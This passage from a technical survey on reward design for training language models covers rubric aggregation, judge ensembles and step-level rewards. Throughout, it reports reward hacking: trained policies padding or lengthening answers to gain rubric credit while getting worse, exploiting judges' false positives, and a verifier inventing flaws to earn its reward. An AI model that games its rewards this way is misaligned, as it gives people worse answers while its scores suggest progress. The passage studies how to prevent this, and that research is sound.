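Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network except for their output layers, ensembles whose members differ in small trainable add-ons, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Ensembles with different add-ons were less prone to reward hacking than those with different output layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding, since members that share more of their network probably make more of the same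 mistakes.

There is much less evidence on training with panels of model judges. Gupta and Joshi discuss two studies of smarter ways to combine correlated judges, but neither study used the combined verdict as a reward. Researchers have tested repairs to a single judge more directly. One team searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs, although a fresh search found new strings that the repaired judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In the arithmetic experiment with built-in triggers, a perfect checker had to supply the reward every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

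A developer who can afford three cheap judges would therefore probably do better to buy one strong judge. Any money left over should go to a different kind of verifier, such as a program that checks the same fact, because it is less likely than a second judge to miss the same errors.

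## Turning many verdicts into one reward

Once the verifiers have returned their verdicts, a rule has to combine them into a single number. This step, called *aggregation*, determines which shortcomings an answer can make up for. Under a weighted sum, an answer can miss the most important criterion and recover the points by meeting several easier ones, which researchers call *compensation*.

### Five rules for the same verdicts

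Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a developer grades the answers on six criteria, which carry equal weight even though the first is critical. On getting help, an answer should (1) say that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical care, (2) list danger signs such as trouble breathing, and (3) say what temperature counts as a fever. On care at home, it should (4) recommend frequent feeds, (5) recommend light clothing, and (6) warn against aspirin.

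Answer A meets only the first three criteria. Answer B meets criteria 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it meets two of the three criteria in each group, but it never mentions urgent care. Answer C meets every criterion except 1. In the formulas below, c is again the verdict on a criterion, either 1 or 0.

| Rule | Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆) / 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
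| All criteria required | c₁ × c₂ × … × c₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups that must hold together | (c₁c₂c₃ + c₄c₅c₆) / 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hard gate on criterion 1 | c₁ × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆) / 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One overall score | Judge reads the rubric and gives a grade from 1 to 10, rescaled to 0–1 | depends on the judge | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |

B scores higher than A under the sum but lower under grouping. A and C tie under grouping because the rule still adds the groups together, so complete advice on home care makes up for the missing advice on urgent care. A ranks above both B and C only under the gate. If the criteria have different weights, each group's weight is the total weight of its criteria.

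Developers use gates where one failure makes the rest worthless. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a tool path that causes a collision or gouges the part scores zero, however closely the simulated part matches the reference. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, uses a milder gate, in which breaking a non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty score on only one dimension of the rubric. Image training uses similar gates, and when solution steps are scored separately, the reward is sometimes the lowest step score instead of the sum.

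### A higher score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of compensation in training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each, with a weighted sum as the reward. They evaluated the model on two measures. *Rubric coverage* is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for this person, for instance whether it clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, scored the answers on both measures. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65.

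Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have seen an improvement. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid a referral too wordy to act on.

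The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups before training and to rewrite each group as a short description. The judge returns one verdict per group, and a group counts only if the answer satisfies everything in it. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the group regardless of the rest of the answer, such as delaying urgent care. One rubric, for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20).

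Grouping changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose the policy meets each of the six fever criteria independently with some probability. Under the sum, raising any one probability by 10 percentage points increases the expected reward by 10 / 6, or about 1.7 points out of 100, whether the criterion is hard or trivial. Under grouping, the gain also depends on the other two criteria in the group. If the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, the gain is 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4 points. If it meets each 30% of the time, the gain is less than half a point. Improving on an easy criterion therefore adds little reward when the policy usually fails the others in its group.

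ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Its reply about the baby was half as long and met both criteria. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. Trained policies still scored well below untrained ones on appropriateness. One reason is that a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. In the car accident rubric, an answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

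Grouping also slowed the decline but did not stop it. In a repeat of the smaller model's runs, appropriateness started at 55.8. With the sum, it fell to 35.9 after 50 steps and 23.8 after 300. With ProRubric, it fell to 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 after 300.

### Other explanations for the decline

The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out what caused the loss:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
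|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty on drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, with one criterion added for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
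| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with a mild penalty on drift | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. A strong penalty on drift (the KL penalty) restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy from learning much. A mild penalty worked far better with ProRubric than with the sum, which scored only 27.9 and 27.7 under the same penalty. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

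The training data was not the cause either. Plain fine-tuning used published answers to the same kinds of prompts, with each answer chosen as the best of six by rubric score. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and did as well as ProRubric on HealthBench, so selecting answers with a rubric doesn't have to cause this damage. However, fine-tuning lowered scores on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered them.

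The paper's results suggest that what the rubric omitted mattered about as much as how the verdicts were combined, although the paper attributes the loss to aggregation and not to the medical criteria. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, recovered 8.2.

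Strictness does not seem essential. Giving partial credit for each ProRubric group produced almost the same appropriateness (36.3), as did using one overall score for the unmodified list. The harm seems to come from scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores, which fits the success of the single grade in Gunjal and colleagues' trials. A developer can try a single grade before regrouping anything, though this makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

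### Testing the incentives before training

The same researchers found a way to detect the problem without training a policy. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained policies do, then measured how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, wording unchanged | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
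| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases show that changes of about one point mean little. Under the sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points and deleting the key advice subtracts 0.9, so an answer that does both should score about 6 points higher. ProRubric gives much less credit for naming an item, and its failure clauses impose a large penalty for the needless test.

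No rule lowered the score much when the key advice was deleted, though, possibly because many of the original answers had already failed the group containing it. ProRubric also still rewarded correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for. In 35 medical cases where the researchers could match the amount of added text, such additions earned 48.8 points under ProRubric and 41.4 under the sum. This helps explain why answers from the model trained with ProRubric still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

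Grading the 300 original and 1,500 edited answers for this test would cost about $1 to $25 at the model prices given for verifiers, far less than discovering the same incentive after a training run.

### Why writing improved and medicine got worse

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges who saw no rubric compared the sum-trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. In every domain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately scored appropriateness on four general criteria, including answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material.

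| Domain | Untrained model wins (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Untrained model wins (GPT-5.6-luna) | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The win rates leave out ties. On every measure, writing improved and medicine got worse. The two judges disagreed almost completely in science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The judges also disagreed about ProRubric in medicine, where the untrained model won 33.1% of decided comparisons according to one judge and 80.2% according to the other, so it is unclear whether ProRubric improved medical answers.

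The edit test explains part of the pattern. Many medical criteria can be met by mentioning something, while science criteria more often require a derivation. In science, 195 of 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. But the sum still rewarded unrequested substance in all four domains, and the researchers leave open why writing improved anyway. Rewarding extra material can be right when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests coverage of the scientific literature, the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

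### What strict rules cost

The main argument for the sum is that it gives partial credit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues defend weighted criteria on this ground in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, and their policy also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to its training documents. Strict rules lose much of this information. Suppose a policy meets each of the six fever criteria half the time, independently, and writes eight answers. If the reward requires all six criteria, an answer earns it with probability 1/64, and 88% of the time all eight answers get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the criteria are split into two groups of three and the reward counts the groups fully met, this happens 12% of the time. With a sum it almost never happens.

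When a version of ProRubric used a single group, all the answers in about two thirds of its sets received the same reward. Its appropriateness score was still 36.9, but its coverage score of 33.5 was lower than with several groups.

Strict rules also magnify verifier errors. Yu and colleagues' trained judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but with about three criteria per answer, it got every criterion right on only 87.3% of answers. If a group had eight criteria and the judge had an independent 5% chance of error on each, it would reject a fully correct answer 34% of the time.

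Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a softer alternative to gates. They record which criteria depend on others, as credit for using evidence depends on getting the facts right. If a prerequisite looks unmet, the dependent criterion keeps some of its credit:

adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ).

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is its score for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the use of evidence and 0.3 for the facts, which are a strong prerequisite. The credit for the use of evidence is then 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40, whereas a gate that treated the facts as wrong would reduce it to zero.

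On 500 HealthBench prompts, a policy scored 62.9 when trained with the softer rule, 56.7 with the plain sum, and 54.6 with hard gates. The ranking was the same on two other benchmarks and with a second policy. On human-labeled cases, hard gates preserved only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 65% for the softer rule.

Strict gates lost to the sum here, although strict groups beat it in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A likely reason is that the judge there gave one verdict on a whole group, while gates combine separate verdicts, each with its own chance of error. A gate is safest when a program decides whether an answer passes.

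### Setting the weights

Giving a critical criterion more weight may be the simplest way to limit compensation, but ruling it out takes a large weight. In the fever example, criterion 1 needs more than twice the weight of each other criterion for A to beat B, more than three times for A to beat C, and more than five times to outweigh all the others combined. With 30 criteria, it would need a far larger weight. In the reweighting control above, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which were 13.5% of the total, and dropped formatting and duplicate criteria. If the original weights were roughly equal, the non-critical criteria still held about 60% of the positive weight.

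Weights also don't account for how hard each criterion is to learn. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers that ran too long, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy with the paper's own training method rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight also had a more predictable effect after this change.

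Most weights are still chosen by hand, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be hard to tune. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often three kinds of weights rank a whole set of answers correctly: equal weights, a benchmark's official weights (3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones), and learned weights. The official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten comparisons and matched them in two, even though the correct ranking was based on the official weights. A small network that learned weights from labeled rankings beat equal weights in nine of the ten, usually by less than two points, but it needs labeled data and can overfit.

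### Criteria on different scales

The official weights had so little effect because a criterion's influence also depends on how widely the judge's scores for it vary. Fan and colleagues' judges scored each criterion by how much more likely "yes" was than "no". Suppose a judge averages +10 for answers that meet one criterion and −10 for answers that don't, but only +1 and −1 for a vaguer criterion. With equal weights, the first criterion has ten times the influence of the second.

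Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made rankings worse. The share of sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with one judge, and from 37.0% to 22.0% with a stronger judge on a harder dataset. Dividing the vaguer criterion's scores by their small gap also enlarges the noise in them. Converting the scores to yes or no produced many ties and lowered the shares further, to 31.4% and 17.2%.

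Fan and colleagues address this by clipping extreme scores. For each prompt, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster, find the median of each, and limit every score to the range between the two medians. If the medians are −4 and 6, a score of 20 counts as 6, and no criterion can separate two answers by more than 10. Clipping raised the two figures to 77.2% and 42.1%. Training on clipped scores raised a small model from 43.3 to 52.2 on a writing benchmark, while training on unclipped scores raised it to 45.8. They did not train a policy on yes/no verdicts, the more usual choice, so the experiment does not show whether clipping would do better.

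GRPO learns only from differences between answers, so even a yes/no criterion with a fixed weight has more influence when answers vary more in whether they meet it. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, the weighted score for an essential criterion (weight 1.0) that 99% of answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.10. The score for an optional criterion (weight 0.3) that half of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the optional criterion does more to separate the answers. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, describes the same problem for any sum of rewards in which one part varies much more than the rest.

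Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO can also lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one of two answers meets neither of two criteria. GRPO gives the answers adjusted rewards of −1 and +1 whether the other answer meets one criterion or both. They instead normalize each criterion's reward before adding the rewards together, which gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. They then rescale the totals across the whole batch. In a task where a small model learned to call software tools, this method raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

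Separate normalization divides by each criterion's standard deviation, so meeting a criterion that only one of eight answers meets is worth 3.0, compared with 2.0 for a criterion that half of them meet. This helps the policy learn rare skills, but it also gives extra weight to a verifier's isolated false positives.

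## Rewarding the steps as well as the result

A rubric usually has separate criteria for different qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and tone. *Process supervision* instead treats each step of a solution as a criterion, so the reward depends on the steps as well as the result. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the result. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a patient reader can check the steps leading to it.

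An old classroom mistake shows how grading the steps and grading the result can disagree. The equation to solve is (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4. Solution A starts from the claim that, because the product is 4, one of the factors must be 4. Setting x + 3 = 4 gives x = 1, and setting 2 − x = 4 gives x = −2, which are the right answers. But the rule is false, since 2 × 2 is also 4. If the product were 6, the same reasoning would give 3 and −4 instead of the correct 0 and −1. Solution B has correct algebra until a sign error at the end makes its answers wrong.

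| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One factor must be 4 (wrong) | x + 3 = 4, so x = 1 (right) | 2 − x = 4, so x = −2 (right) | Answers 1 and −2 (right) | 1 |
| B | −x² − x + 6 = 4 (right) | x² + x − 2 = 0 (right) | (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0 (right) | Answers 2 and −1 (wrong) | 0 |

GRPO with an outcome reward makes every token of A more likely, including the false rule, and every token of B less likely, including three correct steps. Step rewards would penalize only one step in each solution.

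### More right answers, or better reasons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, reported the first large comparison, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. One model was given five worked examples and then trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another was trained to imitate complete human solutions. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions with right answers, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct number of face masks.

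When a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions, the shares with a wrong step fell to 12.4% and 4.4%. Even a reward model trained only on final-answer labels helped. Its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The figures for wrong steps are also rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to agree on an error, and 22.8% if one was enough.

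Step labels made the reasoning sounder but produced few extra right answers. After reinforcement learning, the best policy trained against an outcome-based reward model got 12.7% of final answers wrong, and the one trained against a step-based reward model got 12.9% wrong.

A year later, OpenAI found that judging each step also led to clearly more right answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They then compared a reward model trained on step labels with one trained on final outcomes. For each of 500 test problems, each model picked one of 1,860 solutions. The step-based model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the outcome-based model did so 72.4%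 of the time. Taking the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which makes the comparison less reliable. Lightman and colleagues therefore had their large step model label identical sets of solutions for smaller reward models, and training on step labels still gave better results at every dataset size. The two methods performed about equally when there were few step labels and many outcome labels, which the researchers think explains DeepMind's result. However, they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training a model on the step scores would be a harder test.

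### Labels without annotators

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to derive step labels from the final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a second model to complete the solution several times from a given step. The step's *hard* label is 1 if any completion reaches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Its *soft* label is the share of completions that reach it. If three of eight do, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

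Training with this reward after each step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training with an outcome-based reward model raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. These results are better evidence than OpenAI's that rewarding steps helps in training, although the baseline used a learned outcome model and not an exact check of the answer.

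*Math-Shepherd* also checked its automatic labels against 160 steps labeled by hand. Hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time, but more completions made them less accurate because a wrong step had more chances to lead to the right answer. If a completion that starts from a wrong step still reaches the right answer one time in ten, the step passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, with four completions and 57% with eight. The howler is an extreme case of this bias. Any model that continues from "one factor must be 4" will reach the right answers, 1 and −2, so the false rule gets the highest score.

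Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much this matters in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained step models on labels from different sources and gave them two tests. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if it does well on both flawed and sound solutions. In the other test, the model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

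| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the mistake (F1) | Picking one of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues explain that completions estimate the chance of future success, not whether the current step is correct. A model trained on them tends to accept flawed solutions with right answers, and a test that scores only answers rewards this. In several published step models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were largely grading the answer. None of the three in the table beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. To fix this, the researchers kept only the solutions for which the completions and a model judge agreed on where the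 error was. That discarded about 60% of the data, but the step model was no worse than one trained on the judge's labels alone.

*Implicit* step rewards avoid labeling steps at all. The developer trains a language model on outcomes and compares it with a reference model. In the form given by *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), the reward for a step is

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

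where β is a scaling constant. Over a whole solution these rewards add up to the log-ratio for the entire text, and training fits only that total to the outcome. A step that the trained model finds twice as likely as the reference does earns 0.69β. Filler that both find equally likely earns nothing.

*Process Reinforcement through IMplicit rEwards* (2025), or PRIME, updates the implicit rewards as the policy trains, using only final-answer labels. It reports an average gain of 15.1% over the starting model, but that model had only been fine-tuned, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of step rewards from that of reinforcement learning in general. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that adding real step labels brought no further improvement. Implicit rewards may spread credit usefully, but they are poor at locating errors. In the Qwen team's comparison, two implicit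 models scored about 31 on finding the mistake, while a large outcome-based reward model scored 39.

### Steps that a program can check

A formal checker can replace the learned judge if something translates each step into logic. Z3, a program from Microsoft, determines whether a set of statements can all be true. To check a step, a system gives Z3 the earlier statements and the negation of the new one. If they cannot all be true, the new statement follows from the earlier ones.

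*Rubric as Reward*, a different paper from Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on logic problems using five criteria, one of which was the verdict of the Z3 solver. Rewarding the machine-checkable criteria separately raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 51.8% on 166 hard examples, and worked better than merging the same checks into one score. Training also lowered the model's scores on the softer criteria, including the completeness of its reasoning.

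Translation is the weak point, as the faulty first step of solution A shows. If the system translates that step as a claim about this equation, Z3 will accept it, because the only values that satisfy the equation are 1 and −2, and each makes either x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4 true. Z3 rejects the step only if the system translates it as a rule about any two factors. This kind of checker tests whether a conclusion follows but doesn't check the stated reason for it.

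In some tasks, the steps can be checked formally. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a model assemble programs from typed components and checks each component against its declared inputs and outputs, so it needs no step labels. It argues that using a learned model to judge steps brings back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that exact outcome checks had removed. In a proof assistant such as Lean, checking the result also checks the steps, because the software accepts a proof only if every step follows.

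### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Once each step has a score, a developer has to combine the scores. How they do this matters more than it does for an ordinary rubric, because the number of steps depends on the policy. Suppose a flawed solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The policy then inserts two easy steps, such as restating the question and repeating an earlier line, which score 0.95 each. For comparison, a sound solution has four steps that each score 0.9.

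| Rule | Sound solution | Flawed solution | Flawed solution with two easy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.60 | 2.90 | 4.80 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sum ranks the padded solution above the sound one. The average also rises with padding, though here not by enough to change the order. The product falls a little with every extra step, which gives it a slight bias against long solutions, and the minimum doesn't change. The product and the minimum work about equally well for choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Neither suits step scores that come from sampled completions, because each of those scores already estimates how the whole solution will end. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score works best in that case.

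Human raters, like a formula, can reward steps that add little. In the first phase of OpenAI's labeling, annotators rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or a neutral one if none was positive. The solution often got stuck in an endless series of reasonable steps that made very little progress. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels correct but redundant steps "OK". The label helps only if an "OK" step gets a lower reward than a useful one.

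The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a reinforcement learning method that uses the minimum step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. In the flawed solution, the first three steps would each get 0.2 and the fourth would get zero. The survey gives the same reason for avoiding sums: they accumulate the step model's errors and let the policy exploit any step that scores too high.

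### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Reinforcement learning met this problem long before language models. In a well-known experiment of the 1990s, a simulated bicycle earned rewards for moving toward its goal and paid no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer assigns each state a *potential* Φ, a guess at how promising it is, and rewards each step by the change:

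step reward = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step).

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. This method, *potential-based shaping*, guarantees that any policy that was best under the original reward is still best with the additions, however poor the guesses are.

Suppose the potential Φ is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. It is 0.5 at the start, then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 after the first three steps, and the designer sets it to 0 at the end. The step rewards are the changes in Φ, which are +0.2, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.2 and add up to −0.5. Every solution to the same problem gets the same total because the intermediate potentials cancel. Two filler steps that leave the potential at 0.8 earn zero. But if the designer doesn't fix the final potential, the policy can gain reward by ending in a state that only looks promising.

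Under the usual form of GRPO, adding these rewards into one score per solution has no effect, because they add up to the same constant for every solution and the algorithm subtracts the group average. Shaping only helps an algorithm that credits steps separately. Such an algorithm can penalize the third step in the example immediately, without needing many failed solutions to locate the error. Estimates from sampled completions are a natural choice of potential, and their bias matters less in this role because a potential is supposed to predict the outcome.

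Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the goal, including any flaws in it. If the original reward checks only the answer, solution A still gets full marks despite its false rule. Shaping can make learning faster, but a developer who wants sound reasoning has to change what the policy is rewarded for, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

### The dispute over learned step rewards

DeepSeek researchers helped write *Math-Shepherd*, but about a year later the company trained its reasoning model R1 without learned step rewards. Its 2025 paper on R1 lists these rewards among the unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, general reasoning does not divide clearly into steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned step model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep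 up takes computation and complicates the process. The paper reports that such models are good at ranking finished answers, but concludes that the benefit is too small for large-scale reinforcement learning.

Later results support the warning about hacking. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies on competition problems with the Qwen team's released step model, one of the best of its size at finding mistakes. The figures below are plain averages of their results on six mathematics benchmarks.

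| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores, only where every sampled answer fails | 26.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Replacing the answer check with step scores badly hurt the smaller policy and slightly hurt the larger one. Step scores helped only as a fallback. VeriGate uses the answer check when some sampled answers are right and others wrong, and uses the step model only when all of them are wrong, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from the prompt. The smaller policy got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of the MATH training prompts at the start, and on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary training.

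The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and one benchmark, AMC, accounts for more than two thirds of the 3.0-point gain. A corrected version of GRPO without any step scores averaged 26.6% with the smaller policy, so the step model's contribution may be closer to one point.

VeriGate's credit rule also has a weakness, since it can reward the policy for padding solutions with extra steps. Each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus the average of these sums over every step in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing by raising all the sums by the same amount or the same factor, but padding doesn't raise them in either of these ways. Suppose two failed solutions have four and six steps, and every step scores 0.9. The sums average 2.25 for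 the shorter solution and 3.15 for the longer one, so training favors the longer one for its length. Because of the fallback rule, this problem arises only on prompts where the policy always fails.

The best case for step rewards in small models comes from *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026). It trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, whose reference solutions spell out each calculation. A program credited each step whose result matched one of those calculations, so the model could not earn reward by persuading a judge. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

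| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 |

The ten-point advantage is large and shows that step rewards can raise accuracy when the checks are exact. But the step-only policy also had the least valid reasoning and strayed furthest from the reference length, despite the penalty, which contradicts the abstract's claim that step-only training improved both. Those two measures are imprecise because they rest on 45 questions, though a gap between 22% and 60% is hard to dismiss. Keeping even a tenth of the reward for the answer seems to have prevented most of the damage. However, the mixtures gave inconsistent results. With 10% of the reward for steps and 90% for the answer, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than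 with the answer alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect conflicting signals, but they give only one figure per condition, so variation between runs could also explain the result.

Proofs, however, often have no final answer to check. In DeepSeekMath-V2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself. A trained verifier reads the whole proof, lists its problems and grades it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first the verifier could earn its training reward by giving the right grade while inventing the flaws, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real. Adding this check to the reward raised the rated quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

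The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work, and it earns part of its reward for grading honestly. With a lot of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. This does not reverse the decision on R1, because the verifier looks for errors and then gives one verdict on the whole argument instead of adding up scores for each step. That verdict is much like the single grade from a judge that has read the rubric.

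### When a step check is worth its cost

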